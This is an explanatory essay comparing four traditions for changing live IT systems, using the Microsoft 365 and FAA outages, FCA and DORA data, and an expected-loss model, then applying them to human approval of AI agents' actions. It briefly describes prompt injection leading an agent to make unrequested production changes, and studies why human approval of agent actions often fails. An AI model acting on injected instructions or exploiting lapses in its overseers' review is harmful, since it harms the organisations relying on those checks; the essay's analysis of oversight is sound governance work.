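# IT Change Control, Error Budgets, Database Administration and Continuous Deployment as Templates for Governing AI Agents

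## Four traditions for changing live systems, and what AI agents alter

Change management is the practice of deciding who may alter a running computer system, when they may do it, and what has to happen first. Engineers use "production" to mean the running system that customers or staff depend on, as opposed to a test copy. *What is IT change management*, a guide from Atlassian, which sells change management software, defines a change as anything added, modified or removed that could affect a service. Examples include a new program, a new router, an edited setting or a deleted table of data.

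Four sets of rules for changing live systems have developed since the 1960s. Under ITIL, a framework that began in the British government, engineers get approval before making a change. Database administrators restrict who can access the data and keep copies so that they can restore anything lost. Teams that practice continuous deployment release small changes many times a day and reverse the bad ones. Site reliability engineering (SRE), which began at Google, sets a limit on how much a service may fail and slows changes once the service reaches it. Organizations that give AI agents access to production systems are now copying these rules, which were designed for human engineers and fixed scripts.

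### Why changes need rules

Roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system, according to *Introduction*, the first chapter of Google's 2016 book on SRE. The chapter gives no count or method for the figure, so it is best read as a practitioner's estimate. Two large failures in November 2026 fit the pattern.

On November 12, 2026, Microsoft's cloud office services, including Outlook email and Teams, failed for customers around the world. The impact lasted just under 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. In July, to fix an earlier problem, Microsoft had updated the gateway servers that carry traffic to its email service, and the update contained a hidden defect that caused the outage. The update was released in stages over several weeks and then ran worldwide for more than three months without incident, according to Information Age's *Microsoft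 says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which cites the company's preliminary report. Load tests had missed the defect because Microsoft ran them only on older, weaker machines, which were less prone to it.

According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), three conditions then coincided: planned maintenance had taken some servers out of use, Teams traffic had moved onto the email gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal, and it would have done no harm without the defect. Instead, servers locked up, and the network sent their traffic to healthy servers, which locked up too, until more than 80% of the gateways had stopped responding. Engineers restarted servers, but these failed again as soon as traffic returned.

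The next afternoon the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide for more than four hours. Its contractor, L3Harris, had been replacing a copper line with fiber and installing a new router at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. According to the FAA account that Hanson (2026) summarizes in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds destabilized the network, and the instability reached 17 of the agency's 22 en route control centers. The FAA counted about 12,462 canceled flights but said the halt did not directly cause all of them.

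The parties still disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while the router's maker says the device worked as its installer had configured it. The head of the FAA told Congress on December 1 that the preliminary root cause was a "bad installation," according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). The FAA usually does this kind of routine work overnight at major sites but allowed it in the daytime at remote ones because it considered the risk low. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said similar jobs had gone ahead thousands of times without incident, according to *FAA must rethink when upgrades are made after nationwide ground stop* (Silverman, 2026).

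Neither failure has a known link to AI, as Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work*, an analysis for AI governance professionals. Both organizations had procedures. Microsoft had released its update in stages, and Duffy said the FAA does risk assessments "on everything."

### Developers and operators

Organizations often can't solve this problem by changing their systems less. Microsoft's July update was itself a repair. According to Duffy, the FAA had to replace the copper line with fiber because the telecom provider required it. Most companies face the further difficulty that some people are under pressure to change systems while others are under pressure to keep them as they are.

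Companies have traditionally divided this work between developers, who write software and want users to adopt new features, and operators, or system administrators, who keep the service running and respond when it breaks. If most outages follow a change, the features developers want to release are a risk to operators. In Google's starkest description of this conflict, developers want to launch anything at any time, and operators never want to change a system once it works.

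In the same chapter's account of the quarrel, operators add a review before each launch, and the review may come to include a check for every problem that ever caused an outage. Developers respond by making fewer changes that count as launches. They make "flag flips" (switching on code already dormant in production) or "incremental updates" instead, or they divide the product so that fewer features fall under review. This account comes from one company and introduces that company's own solution, but Atlassian describes much the same standoff, in which developers find that documentation keeps them from their real work and operators see every approval they give up as added risk.

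### Where the four traditions came from

Database administration is the oldest of the four and has no single founder. During the 1960s and 1970s, banks, airlines, manufacturers and governments moved records out of separate files and into shared databases that many programs used at once. Database administrators took on the job of looking after the data for all those programs. A 1974 book by Richard Nolan, *Managing the Data Resource Function*, may be the earliest systematic treatment in English of large-scale IT management, according to ITWeb Brainstorm's *Identity management timeline* (2007). As the book's title suggests, the field treated data as a resource to be managed, since a company can reinstall a broken program but cannot recover a lost customer list without a copy.

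ITIL, originally the Information Technology Infrastructure Library, came out of the British civil service, where the Central Computer and Telecommunications Agency began collecting good practice in the mid-1980s, according to the University of Utah's *ITIL 4 history, guiding principles, and best practices*. The government was buying poor IT services and wanted better ones at lower cost, according to IT Process Wiki's *History of ITIL*. The agency released ITIL in 1989, and the series grew to some 30 books. This origin helps explain ITIL's emphasis on records and permission, because in a large bureaucracy with many suppliers, the person proposing a change may not know who else relies on the system. CIO Index's *History of ITIL* puts the framework at Version 5, and change control is one of its many practices. ITIL 4 introduced the name "change control," but IT teams objected that it sounded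 bureaucratic, and the framework's owners settled on "change enablement."

Site reliability engineering (SRE) dates from 2003, when Ben Treynor Sloss, until then purely a software engineer, joined Google to run a production team of seven. He staffed the team with people who could program, expecting them to get bored with manual tasks and write software to do them. Google capped operational work at 50% of the team's time to leave time for writing that software. Google developed SRE for its own services, which were growing so fast that a conventional operations group would have had to grow with the traffic. Its engineers published a book on the method in 2016.

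DevOps took shape around 2009, mostly among web companies. That year John Allspaw and Paul Hammond of the photo site Flickr gave a talk on how its developers and operators worked together to deploy ten or more times a day, and Patrick Debois organized the first DevOpsDays conference, in Ghent. The two trades had already been converging for some time. Packt's *Real-World SRE* recounts that as computers became smaller and more of a commodity, programmers spent more time on infrastructure and administrators wrote more complex code to maintain it. Google's *How SRE Relates to DevOps* describes DevOps as a broad set of principles, whereas SRE is also a job. The DevOps practice that bears most directly on live systems is continuous deployment, in which a change that passes its automated tests goes to production without waiting for a scheduled release.

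### One accounting for all four

These traditions use different vocabularies, which makes them hard to compare. A simple product helps:

expected loss = number of changes × probability that each fails × damage per hour × hours to recover

The number of changes covers a period such as a month. The probability is the change failure rate, the share of changes that cause a failure needing repair. *The ROI of DevOps Transformation*, from the software delivery research program DORA, measures this rate by how often engineers have to roll a change back (return the system to its earlier state) or patch it in a hurry.

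Damage per hour depends on what the service is worth and on the blast radius, which is how much of the system one failure can damage. The FAA's blast radius was very large. Roda notes that its backup communications ran on the same network as the main ones, so they offered no independent fallback. Hours to recover include the time it takes to find the fault. The FAA's network stabilized once L3Harris blocked the sites in Arkansas and in Amarillo, Texas, that were the source of the flood, but Duffy complained that the contractor took too long to find them.

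| Tradition | Main rule | Factor it mainly works on |
|---|---|---|
| ITIL change control | Approve first, if need be through an advisory board | Probability of failure |
| Database administration | Limit permissions, keep backups | Damage per hour; hours to recover |
| Continuous deployment | Ship small changes, to a few users first, and reverse bad ones | All but the number of changes, which it lets rise |
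| SRE | Set an "error budget" for failure | The total; when it runs out, the number of changes falls |

Suppose a company makes 40 changes a month and 5% of them fail. Atlassian cites an undated figure from the research firm Gartner that many organizations put the cost of downtime at more than $300,000 an hour, so assume a complete outage costs this company $300,000 an hour. If a typical failure lasts two hours and takes out a tenth of the service, at a cost of $30,000 an hour, the expected loss is 40 × 0.05 × $30,000 × 2, or $120,000 a month.

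Halving any one factor saves $60,000. The traditions differ on which factor is easiest to halve and how halving it affects the others. Suppose the company introduces a slower approval process, and its teams respond by bundling the 40 changes into 10 large releases. A large release contains more that can go wrong and more to search through when something does. If 15% of these releases fail and each repair takes four hours, the loss is 10 × 0.15 × $30,000 × 4, or $180,000. The company changes production a quarter as often but loses 50% more. If the reviewers are good enough to hold the failure rate at 5%, however, the loss drops to $60,000 and the approvals have paid off. Much of the argument between ITIL's defenders and its critics is about which of these two cases is more common.

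The product is also a crude estimate, because multiplying averages is only right if damage per hour and recovery time are unrelated. If one failure costs $10,000 an hour for one hour and another costs $50,000 an hour for three, the averages are $30,000 an hour and two hours. Their product is $60,000 per failure, but the true mean is $80,000. In Microsoft's outage the two were related, because the overload that spread the failure from server to server also knocked restarted servers down again, which prolonged the outage.

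Changes also interact, but the product treats them as independent. Microsoft's defect took both maintenance and a traffic shift to trigger. According to Silverman, the US Government Accountability Office found in September 2026 that the FAA was running its modernization from 11,389 project schedules that nobody had integrated.

When failures are rare, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a crew has done a job 3,000 times without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, using the usual 95% confidence bound (three divided by the number of trials). That rate is acceptable when the worst outcome is a silent radio site, but much less so when the same job can stop every departure in the country.

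Finally, the product leaves out the harm from delaying changes, such as a security hole that stays open while a fix waits for approval. It also can't be calculated when recovery is impossible. If someone deletes data that has no backup, there is no recovery time to enter, and the loss is the value of the data.

### What an AI agent alters

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as by running commands or editing code. An agent asked to "fix the checkout page" might restart a server, rewrite some code or alter a database. A chatbot that suggests a command to an engineer is not an agent in this sense, because the engineer decides whether to run it. An ordinary deployment script is not one either, because although it acts on its own, it follows steps that someone wrote and could check beforehand.

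The older rules assume a rough division between scripts and people. Scripts are fast and predictable, so engineers can review a script once and then let it run. People are less predictable, but they work slowly enough that colleagues have some chance of noticing and stopping a mistake. An agent combines the speed of a script with the latitude of a person, which affects every factor in the product.

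AI agents first increase the number of changes. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, says that some organizations are aiming for as much as a fourfold productivity gain from AI coding tools, and that human review cannot grow at that rate. The fourfold gain is a target, not a measured result. If it quadrupled the changes in the example to 160 a month and nothing else differed, the expected loss would rise from $120,000 to $480,000. To bring the loss back to $120,000, the company would have to cut its failure rate from 5% to 1.25%, cut its recovery time from two hours to 30 minutes, or halve both.

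Damage per hour may rise as well. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect an agent's mistakes to reach further and spread faster than a human operator's, partly because an agent often runs with the account of the engineer who started it. The white paper treats such standing, human-like credentials as a severe risk, since a single bad prompt could bring down Google's serving infrastructure worldwide. Employers give engineers broad access partly because they trust them to leave most of it unused. An agent gets the same access but may not show the same restraint every time it runs. If the average failure in the example took out a fifth of the service instead of a tenth, the $480,000 would become $960,000.

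The probability of failure is harder to estimate, because an agent may act differently on the same request. This matters most for rules that rely on repetition. ITIL lets an organization approve a low-risk, repeatable change once, in advance, and Atlassian's examples include replacing a failing router with an identical one. This assumes that the next replacement will go like the last. The FAA's trouble in Arkansas suggests how far that assumption can mislead even with human installers, when the equipment or the line differs a little from site to site, and with an agent the installer's behavior can vary too. A record of 3,000 clean runs also becomes weaker evidence once the supplier replaces the underlying model.

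AI agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which the four traditions had less reason to plan for. An agent reads text as it works, including error messages, web pages and customers' requests, and an attacker can hide instructions in that text. The agent might then use a legitimate account to make a change that nobody in the organization asked for.

But agents could also shorten recovery time. Google argued in its 2016 chapter that "humans add latency," and much of the newer white paper concerns agents that diagnose and repair outages. If the example company's agents quadrupled its changes but also cut the average recovery from two hours to 30 minutes, its expected loss would again be $120,000 a month, provided that the agents' changes failed no more often than its engineers' changes and did no more damage when they failed.

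## How ITIL change control works and how well it has worked

Under ITIL change control, someone who understands a system describes a proposed change, other people consider what could go wrong, and a person or board with the authority must approve it before anyone changes the production system. AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4* quotes the ITIL 4 practice guide, which defines the aim as maximizing successful changes "by properly assessing risks, authorizing changes to proceed, and managing the change schedule."

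### One change from request to review

Suppose a bank wants to upgrade the database software behind its card payments. An engineer first works out which services the upgrade could disrupt and writes a back-out plan, the steps for returning to the old version if the new one fails. Splunk's *Change Management for IT* puts this preparation before the formal request, so the people who judge the request can see the plan. The engineer then opens a ticket that describes the upgrade, the components it affects, and its likely impact and priority.

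The risk assessment comes next. *Learning from Change* (2026) describes a regulated IT organization where engineers note which other teams and changes the work depends on, and software calculates a risk score. The engineers can consult a configuration management database, which is an inventory of the organization's equipment and programs and the links between them. The bank's inventory might show that its fraud checks read from the same database. If the inventory is out of date, everyone may overlook the fraud checks.

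The assessment determines which route the change takes. ITIL has three types of change, and the glossary in *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), defines them in much the same way. A standard change is a common, low-risk change that follows a set procedure, so the organization approves it once, in advance. A normal change goes through the whole process. An emergency change, such as a repair during an outage, must happen as soon as possible, so it takes a faster route. Many firms also label their riskiest changes "major," and these usually need approval from management and the change advisory board (CAB), a group that helps assess, authorize and schedule changes.

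The bank's upgrade is a normal change and probably a major one, so it goes to the CAB. Members from the technical teams and the business might ask whether anyone has rehearsed the back-out plan, or whether the upgrade clashes with the end-of-month payroll run. If they agree to the upgrade, it gets a change window, say from 2 a.m. to 6 a.m. on a Sunday. The window has to include time to back out, so if backing out takes 90 minutes, the engineers must decide by 4:30 whether to go on.

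Afterwards the team reviews whether the upgrade worked and whether any incidents followed. For an emergency change, most of the paperwork moves to this stage. Metropolitan State University's IT department speeds up the assessment and authorization of emergency changes, then completes the documentation and a full review once the work is done (*Change Enablement*).

Approval can prevent only the problems that reviewers can foresee from a description of the change. A board may well catch a clash with payroll, because one of its members runs payroll. It would have had little chance of catching the hidden defect in Microsoft's gateway update, which had passed its load tests. Organizations that require a person to approve an AI agent's actions rely on the same kind of foresight.

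### Freezes, separation of duties and the audit record

A change freeze forbids changes to production for a period, usually when an outage would be especially expensive. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company, under the pseudonym FAANGCompany, whose engineers submit tens of thousands of code changes a day. The company used to block all of them during major revenue events such as the holiday season. This lowered risk but made developers less productive, and the company has since moved to judging risk more flexibly.

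Freezes can also let some changes through. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), a study of releases at Meta, describes a system in which a model gives each code change a risk score and the freeze blocks only changes that score above a threshold. A developer whose change is blocked can rework it to lower the score, wait for the freeze to end (perhaps from Friday until Monday morning), or ask a manager for an exception on one of a set of standard grounds. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a case study at Amazon's Prime Video, also looks for ways to pick out risky changes without "coarse, event-long freezes."

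A freeze temporarily cuts the number of changes to zero. The example company, which makes 40 changes a month, would have about 20 waiting after a two-week freeze, and if its teams released them all at once, they would lose some of the safety the freeze had provided. A freeze also doesn't protect against defects already in production. Microsoft, for example, had finished releasing its faulty update more than three months before the November outage.

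Separation of duties means that the person who makes a change must not be the only one to approve it. The rule guards against both error and fraud, such as a programmer changing payment software to divert money. The payment card industry's security standard and the risk framework for US federal agencies both include such a rule, according to DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019).

Auditors value change control mainly for its records. They can't watch every change, so they ask for evidence that somebody authorized each one, as DORA explains in its current guidance on change approval. A ticket provides this by naming who requested the change and who approved it. During an outage, engineers can use the same record to see what changed just before the trouble began.

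But a company can often produce that evidence without a board. Many companies believe that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate accounts, or SOC 2, an audit standard for service providers, forbids the people who write code from deploying it. According to Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, companies can frequently meet regulators' requirements with automated deployment, approval from someone other than the author, and good logs and access controls. Puppet and CircleCI sell automation, so they have an interest in saying this, but DORA gives similar advice. If they are right, a board can satisfy auditors without preventing failures.

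### What ITIL now asks for

ITIL has moved away from the single change advisory board (CAB). Some criticism of CABs assumes that ITIL required every change to go to the board, which it never did. *Change Enablement in ITIL 4*, from ITSM.tools, lists this as one of the most common misconceptions about the previous edition.

ITIL 4, which settled on the name "change enablement," replaced that model with the "change authority," meaning whoever has the right to authorize a particular kind of change. BMC, a software company, explains that this can be a team, a supervisor, a chief executive, a customer or a regulator, and that a low-risk change doesn't need a board if somebody can approve it locally. ITSM.tools adds peer review and automated checks. Under ITIL 4, a company could let a colleague approve an edited web page and still send the card-payment upgrade to its CAB.

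Version 5, the newest edition, came out in February 2026 and leaves this arrangement largely in place. PeopleCert, which owns ITIL, says 40% of the content is retained, 24% is changed and 36% is new, according to Invensis Learning's *ITIL 4 vs ITIL v5*. Change enablement is still a practice, and Global Knowledge's *ITIL® (Version 5) Certification FAQ* lists it in a module called Plan, Implement & Control. ITIL v5 Compass, a third-party summary, gives the same core steps of registering the change, assessing it and submitting it to the appropriate change authority. The training firm itcko's *ITIL v5* tells organizations that they have no reason to discard their existing processes. Most of the new AI material is separate from change enablement, including an extension module on AI governance listed on ITIL's site.

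Practice has changed more slowly than the guidance. The analyst firm Forrester found in *The New Change Management* that a significant percentage of the organizations it studied still sent every change to a CAB, whatever the risk. Doing so did not correlate with better availability, better business results or a lower change failure rate.

### What the FCA found in a million changes

The most detailed public figures on change boards come from the FCA, which regulates British financial firms. It asked 23 of them (eight wholesale, eight retail and seven insurance) for 18 measures of their changes and incidents in 2019. It also sent questionnaires, held workshops and studied the complete change and incident logs of four more firms. The data covered over a million changes to production systems.

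| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |
| All types | Over 1 million | 1.6% |

Major changes were over twice as likely to cause an incident as other changes, although they generally got more scrutiny. CABs approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the CAB did not reject a single change all year. The FCA questioned how effective CABs were at providing assurance and suggested that many of them worked more like "flight control," coordinating changes without inspecting them.

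The higher failure rate of major changes is weak evidence against the boards. Firms call a change major because they expect it to be risky, and workshop participants blamed the failures on complexity and the difficulty of breaking such changes into smaller pieces. The low failure rate of emergency changes, which get less review, is also weak evidence that review is useless. As the FCA points out, an incident is often already open when engineers make an emergency change, so a failed repair may not count as a new incident.

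A board could also have the same approval rate whether it was good at spotting risky changes or rejected changes at random. Suppose a board sees 100 major changes, approves 90 and rejects 10, and 3.8% of the approved ones fail, which is about 3.4 failures. If the board picked its rejections at random, it prevented about 0.4 failures and blocked more than nine harmless changes. If all ten rejected changes would have failed, it prevented ten failures and cut the total by three-quarters. We can't tell these cases apart from the FCA's figures, because nobody observed what the rejected changes would have done.

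A board that rejects nothing might still do some good, because an engineer who expects hard questions may write a better back-out plan or withdraw a weak proposal before the meeting. The approval rate would not reflect either effect, but a firm that relies on them should be able to identify proposals that were improved or withdrawn. The workshop participants evidently thought boards could do better, since they wanted firms to choose members more carefully and bring in more subject experts.

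The label "major" may be a poor guide to risk. Major changes were about 7% of the total and caused between 13% and 19% of the incidents, depending on which of the FCA's two incident totals is used. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) gives an example in which Meta's risk score flags 10% of code changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The comparison is rough, because Meta's figures illustrate one setting of a model at a very different company, and the British boards may already have prevented some failures among the major changes. But if the gap is even half as large as it looks, boards are giving much of their attention to the wrong changes.

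The FCA's other main finding favors continuous deployment. Firms that released smaller changes more often had higher change success rates than firms with longer release cycles. But the frequent releasers were also more likely to use public cloud services and had little old technology, which was associated with more failures, so the review can't show that releasing more often caused the higher success rates. Firms that described more of their work as DevOps had a slightly higher failure rate, though the FCA considered the sample too small to be conclusive.

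A success rate per change also overstates the safety of firms that split their work into many small changes. In the earlier example, the 40 small changes have a third of the failure rate of the 10 large releases, but they cause two failures a month against 1.5. Their total repair time is lower only because each failure takes half as long to repair. The FCA partly avoided this problem by including the severity and duration of incidents in its measure of success.

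One result supports ITIL's approach. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents from change than firms with newer ones. This too is a correlation, and firms may be more likely to replace their arrangements after a bad year.

### What DORA's surveys can show

The case against external approval rests mostly on a series of surveys by one group of researchers. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, which analyzed more than 9,200 responses, first made this case. It found that IT performance was lower when companies required approval from outside the team, such as from a change board, and higher when teams reviewed their own members' work. External approval slowed delivery considerably and had a "negligible effect on reducing failed changes."

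Three of that report's contributors, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, went further in their 2018 book *Accelerate*. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes their conclusion that external approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all." External approval was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery, but not with the change failure rate. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* says the book used survey data from 2014 to 2017, so it partly reuses the earlier evidence.

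The DORA program repeated the test in 2019 with new questions. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organization required a CAB or a senior manager to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with a lower change failure rate. It did find support for the earlier example's mechanism, in which slower approval leads to larger releases that fail more often.

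The figure of 2.6 is less damning than it sounds because DORA's definition of "low performer" depends partly on speed. DORA sorts respondents by four measures: how often they deploy, how long a change takes to reach production, how fast they restore service and how often changes fail. Waiting for a board delays changes and usually makes deployments less frequent. A company could therefore fall into the low group partly because it has a board, even if its systems were no less reliable. Puppet's 2020 survey of 2,400 people has the same problem to a greater degree. It found that firms with traditional approvals were nine times more likely to be highly inefficient, but it counted multiple approvals and long waiting periods as inefficiency.

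The finding on failure rates matters more, since boards exist to prevent failures. But it is hard to interpret because companies don't adopt boards at random. Suppose companies with fragile systems adopt boards, which cut their rate of failed changes from 10% to 5%, while companies with sturdier systems have no boards and a failure rate of 5%. A survey would find the same rate in both groups and no sign that the boards did anything, although they had halved failures at the companies that had them. DORA observes that organizations often respond to release problems by adding heavier approvals. It treats this as a mistake that makes the problems worse, but it also makes troubled companies more likely to have boards.

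Company size is another possible explanation. Among the smaller, less regulated companies in Puppet's survey, traditional approvals became more common as headcount grew, and success in making changes declined. Large companies have more old systems and more teams to coordinate, whether or not a board approves their changes. DORA controlled for whether an organization had 5,000 or more employees and found a significant effect of size, but that control can't account for how fragile a company's systems are.

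DORA also recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, and it acknowledges that its sample is probably limited to people familiar with DevOps. Respondents reported on their own organizations at a single point in time. In the 2019 model, the link between approvals and performance was statistically weaker than most others, since it was significant at the 5% level and most were significant at the 0.1% level. In the 2014 survey, the change failure rate didn't correlate with any specific practice, so its lack of correlation with boards isn't much evidence about boards in particular.

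It is also unclear how far the result applies to companies that follow ITIL's current advice. *Accelerate* compared requiring approval for all changes with requiring it only for high-risk ones. The second policy had no significant correlation with performance, according to *Management Practices for Software*, a set of study notes on the book. The 2019 survey covered "significant changes" and did find harm. There is therefore fairly good evidence that sending every change to a board slows a company down, but much less on whether a board should review the few changes most likely to do serious damage. A company could settle this by sending a random half of its borderline changes to the board, but DORA says companies won't sacrifice profits to join a control group.

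A clearer process seems to help even when a company keeps its board. Respondents who understood the steps for getting a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in DORA's top group. In Puppet's survey, companies that combined traditional approvals with heavy automation often approved changes without proper consideration, and their teams regularly bypassed the process without consequences. Yet staff at those companies were more confident in their change management than any other group, so a company's satisfaction with its board is poor evidence that the board works.

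DORA recommends having a colleague review each change, which also satisfies separation of duties, and letting automated tests catch what they can. IT Revolution's conference talk *DevOps and CAB* (2023) describes a similar change at the restaurant chain Wendy's, which, working with Google Cloud, identified its CAB as the main constraint on software delivery and adopted a much simpler approval process.

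DORA would keep the CAB, though, to coordinate teams and settle trade-offs between speed and risk. That is close to the "flight control" role that the FCA considered a weakness, but it may be the job boards do best. Someone who keeps the calendar for the whole company might notice what a colleague reading one change in isolation can't see, such as maintenance elsewhere that will remove spare servers during the same peak in demand, as happened at Microsoft.

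## Human approval of agent actions

Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's instructions, can pause before running a command and ask the user to allow or deny it. The user then acts as a change advisory board with one member, but is less independent than an ITIL board because they usually gave the agent the task and are waiting for it to finish.

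A list of actions an agent may always take works like ITIL's standard changes, which an organization approves once in advance. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a pattern in which software checks each proposed action against rules that forbid it, then against rules that allow it, and passes whatever is left to a person. Users often write allow rules that are much looser than a standard change, which covers one specific job. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. It puts the share that allow every shell command at 5%, and the share that allow anything run through a language such as Python at 43%. A rule that allows Python covers whatever a Python program can do, including deleting a database.

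Agents can also open the change ticket. PeopleCert's *Exploring the future of ITIL roles in an Agentic AI world* suggests they could assess a change, simulate its outcome and automate its approval too, though a company that let one agent do all of this would lose separation of duties. By contrast, according to *Learning from Change*, the bank ING requires a ticket even for a change that repairs an incident, and the product owner must approve anything that goes to production.

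### One restart under CAGE-1

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) sets out a framework for judging whether a company's agents are ready for live use. In one of its cases, an agent detects a degraded service and proposes restarting a production component. Sure offers the cases as illustrations, so they describe how the controls should work but don't provide evidence of how well they work.

Suppose a bank's card-payment service slows down at 2 p.m. on a weekday, and an agent asks to restart one of its components. The request goes to a tool broker, which is software between the agent and the production system. The broker first classifies the action. A restart changes a production system, so it needs further checks, unlike reading a log. The broker next checks the blast radius. The restart would interrupt payments for a minute and might also interrupt the fraud checks. The broker then checks whether the agent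 has authority to restart this component and whether the bank's change policy allows a restart at that hour.

The broker sends the request to the on-call engineer because the impact is high and 2 p.m. is outside the change window. The restart command is prepared but does not run until the engineer approves it. Before the command runs, the system writes a receipt that lists the incident, the policy, the tool and the approver. The receipt also includes an identifier that lets an auditor replay the decision and test whether the same request would have gone through without the approval.

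An agent without these controls would treat the restart as an ordinary tool call. It would use whatever credentials its automation tool already had and might act before it had enough evidence that a restart would help. Anyone investigating afterwards would have to reconstruct what happened from fragmentary logs.

Sure acknowledges that acting directly is faster than waiting for approval. At the example company from earlier, a fault in a tenth of the service costs $30,000 an hour, so a 20-minute wait costs $10,000. If a mistaken restart would cause another $300,000 of damage, the wait pays for itself only if approvers stop at least one mistaken restart in every 30 requests. If they stop fewer, because the agent rarely makes mistakes or because they miss most of them, the company would do better to let the agent act.

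The broker's checks also rely on the bank's inventory being accurate. If the inventory is out of date, the broker may treat the restart as minor and never send it to the engineer.

### Two thousand requests a day

An engineer can carefully consider one restart, but a company with 50 agents that each raise 40 requests a day has 2,000 to answer. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes 16.7 hours a day, which is full-time work for two people.

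Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how the information in an approval prompt affects what reviewers decide and how long they take. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. In one scenario, the agent asks to send an approved auditor a file it built from invoice rows that the user had told it not to share. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

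| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Hours for 2,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 9.1 |
| Exact command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 13.0 |
| User's instructions and full history as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 21.4 |
| Same facts, with the consequence summarized | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 18.4 |

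The last column gives the total time for the 2,000 requests if each takes the median time. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts: the exact command, the user's instructions and what the agent had already done. The further gain from summarizing the consequence was small enough to be due to chance. Adding detail has limits, however. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors in long lists of an agent's steps, and condensing the lists could hide the errors.

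The volunteers answered only 12 requests each, and half of those were bad. A reviewer whose requests are nearly all harmless has less reason to look closely and more time to get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, then the catch rate falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches a floor of 20% at the 65th.

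Turan applied the model to 125 agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases. When all of them went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when only the riskiest 64% of actions were sent. More review made the system less safe, but this result follows directly from the fatigue curve the model assumes, and no human reviewers took part.

### What reviewers catch

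Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve it. It hired 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic reports that 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

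The decline supports Turan's assumption that reviewers get worse as they review more, but these reviewers were far worse from the start than those in the simulation. They missed five out of six dangerous commands while still fresh, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. The testers may have been unusually careless because they were in a test environment with none of their own systems at risk. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was promoting an automatic alternative to the prompts.

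In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. Like the British change boards' 90% approval rate, these figures are weak evidence by themselves, because most requests are probably harmless. The planted command is better evidence because the experimenters knew that people should refuse it.

Experienced users also switch the approval prompts off more often. New users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which summarizes an Anthropic study. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of work steps against 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step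 to intervening when something goes wrong. That can work for a long editing job, but a destructive command may finish before anybody notices it.

Some approval prompts give the reviewer little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. A user who approves a routine-looking request to run a script called setup.py is approving everything inside the script. More effort from the reviewer doesn't always help either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people ran tests and inspected an agent's output but didn't make the one check that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects on some tasks than on others.

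### Three ways to rescue approval

Critics conclude that approval becomes a formality. Markus Nispel, a chief technology officer at the network company Extreme Networks, argues in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that people should judge outcomes instead of reviewing every action. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that long use of automated systems weakens the skills reviewers need. They still want human oversight, but with developers designing agents around what overseers can actually do.

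One option is to require human approval only for actions that are irreversible or could do great damage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a version of this in OpenAI's Operator agent, which asks before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites and declines some tasks. If only 5% of the 2,000 daily requests needed approval, one person could review those 100 requests in three hours and 20 minutes, at two minutes each.

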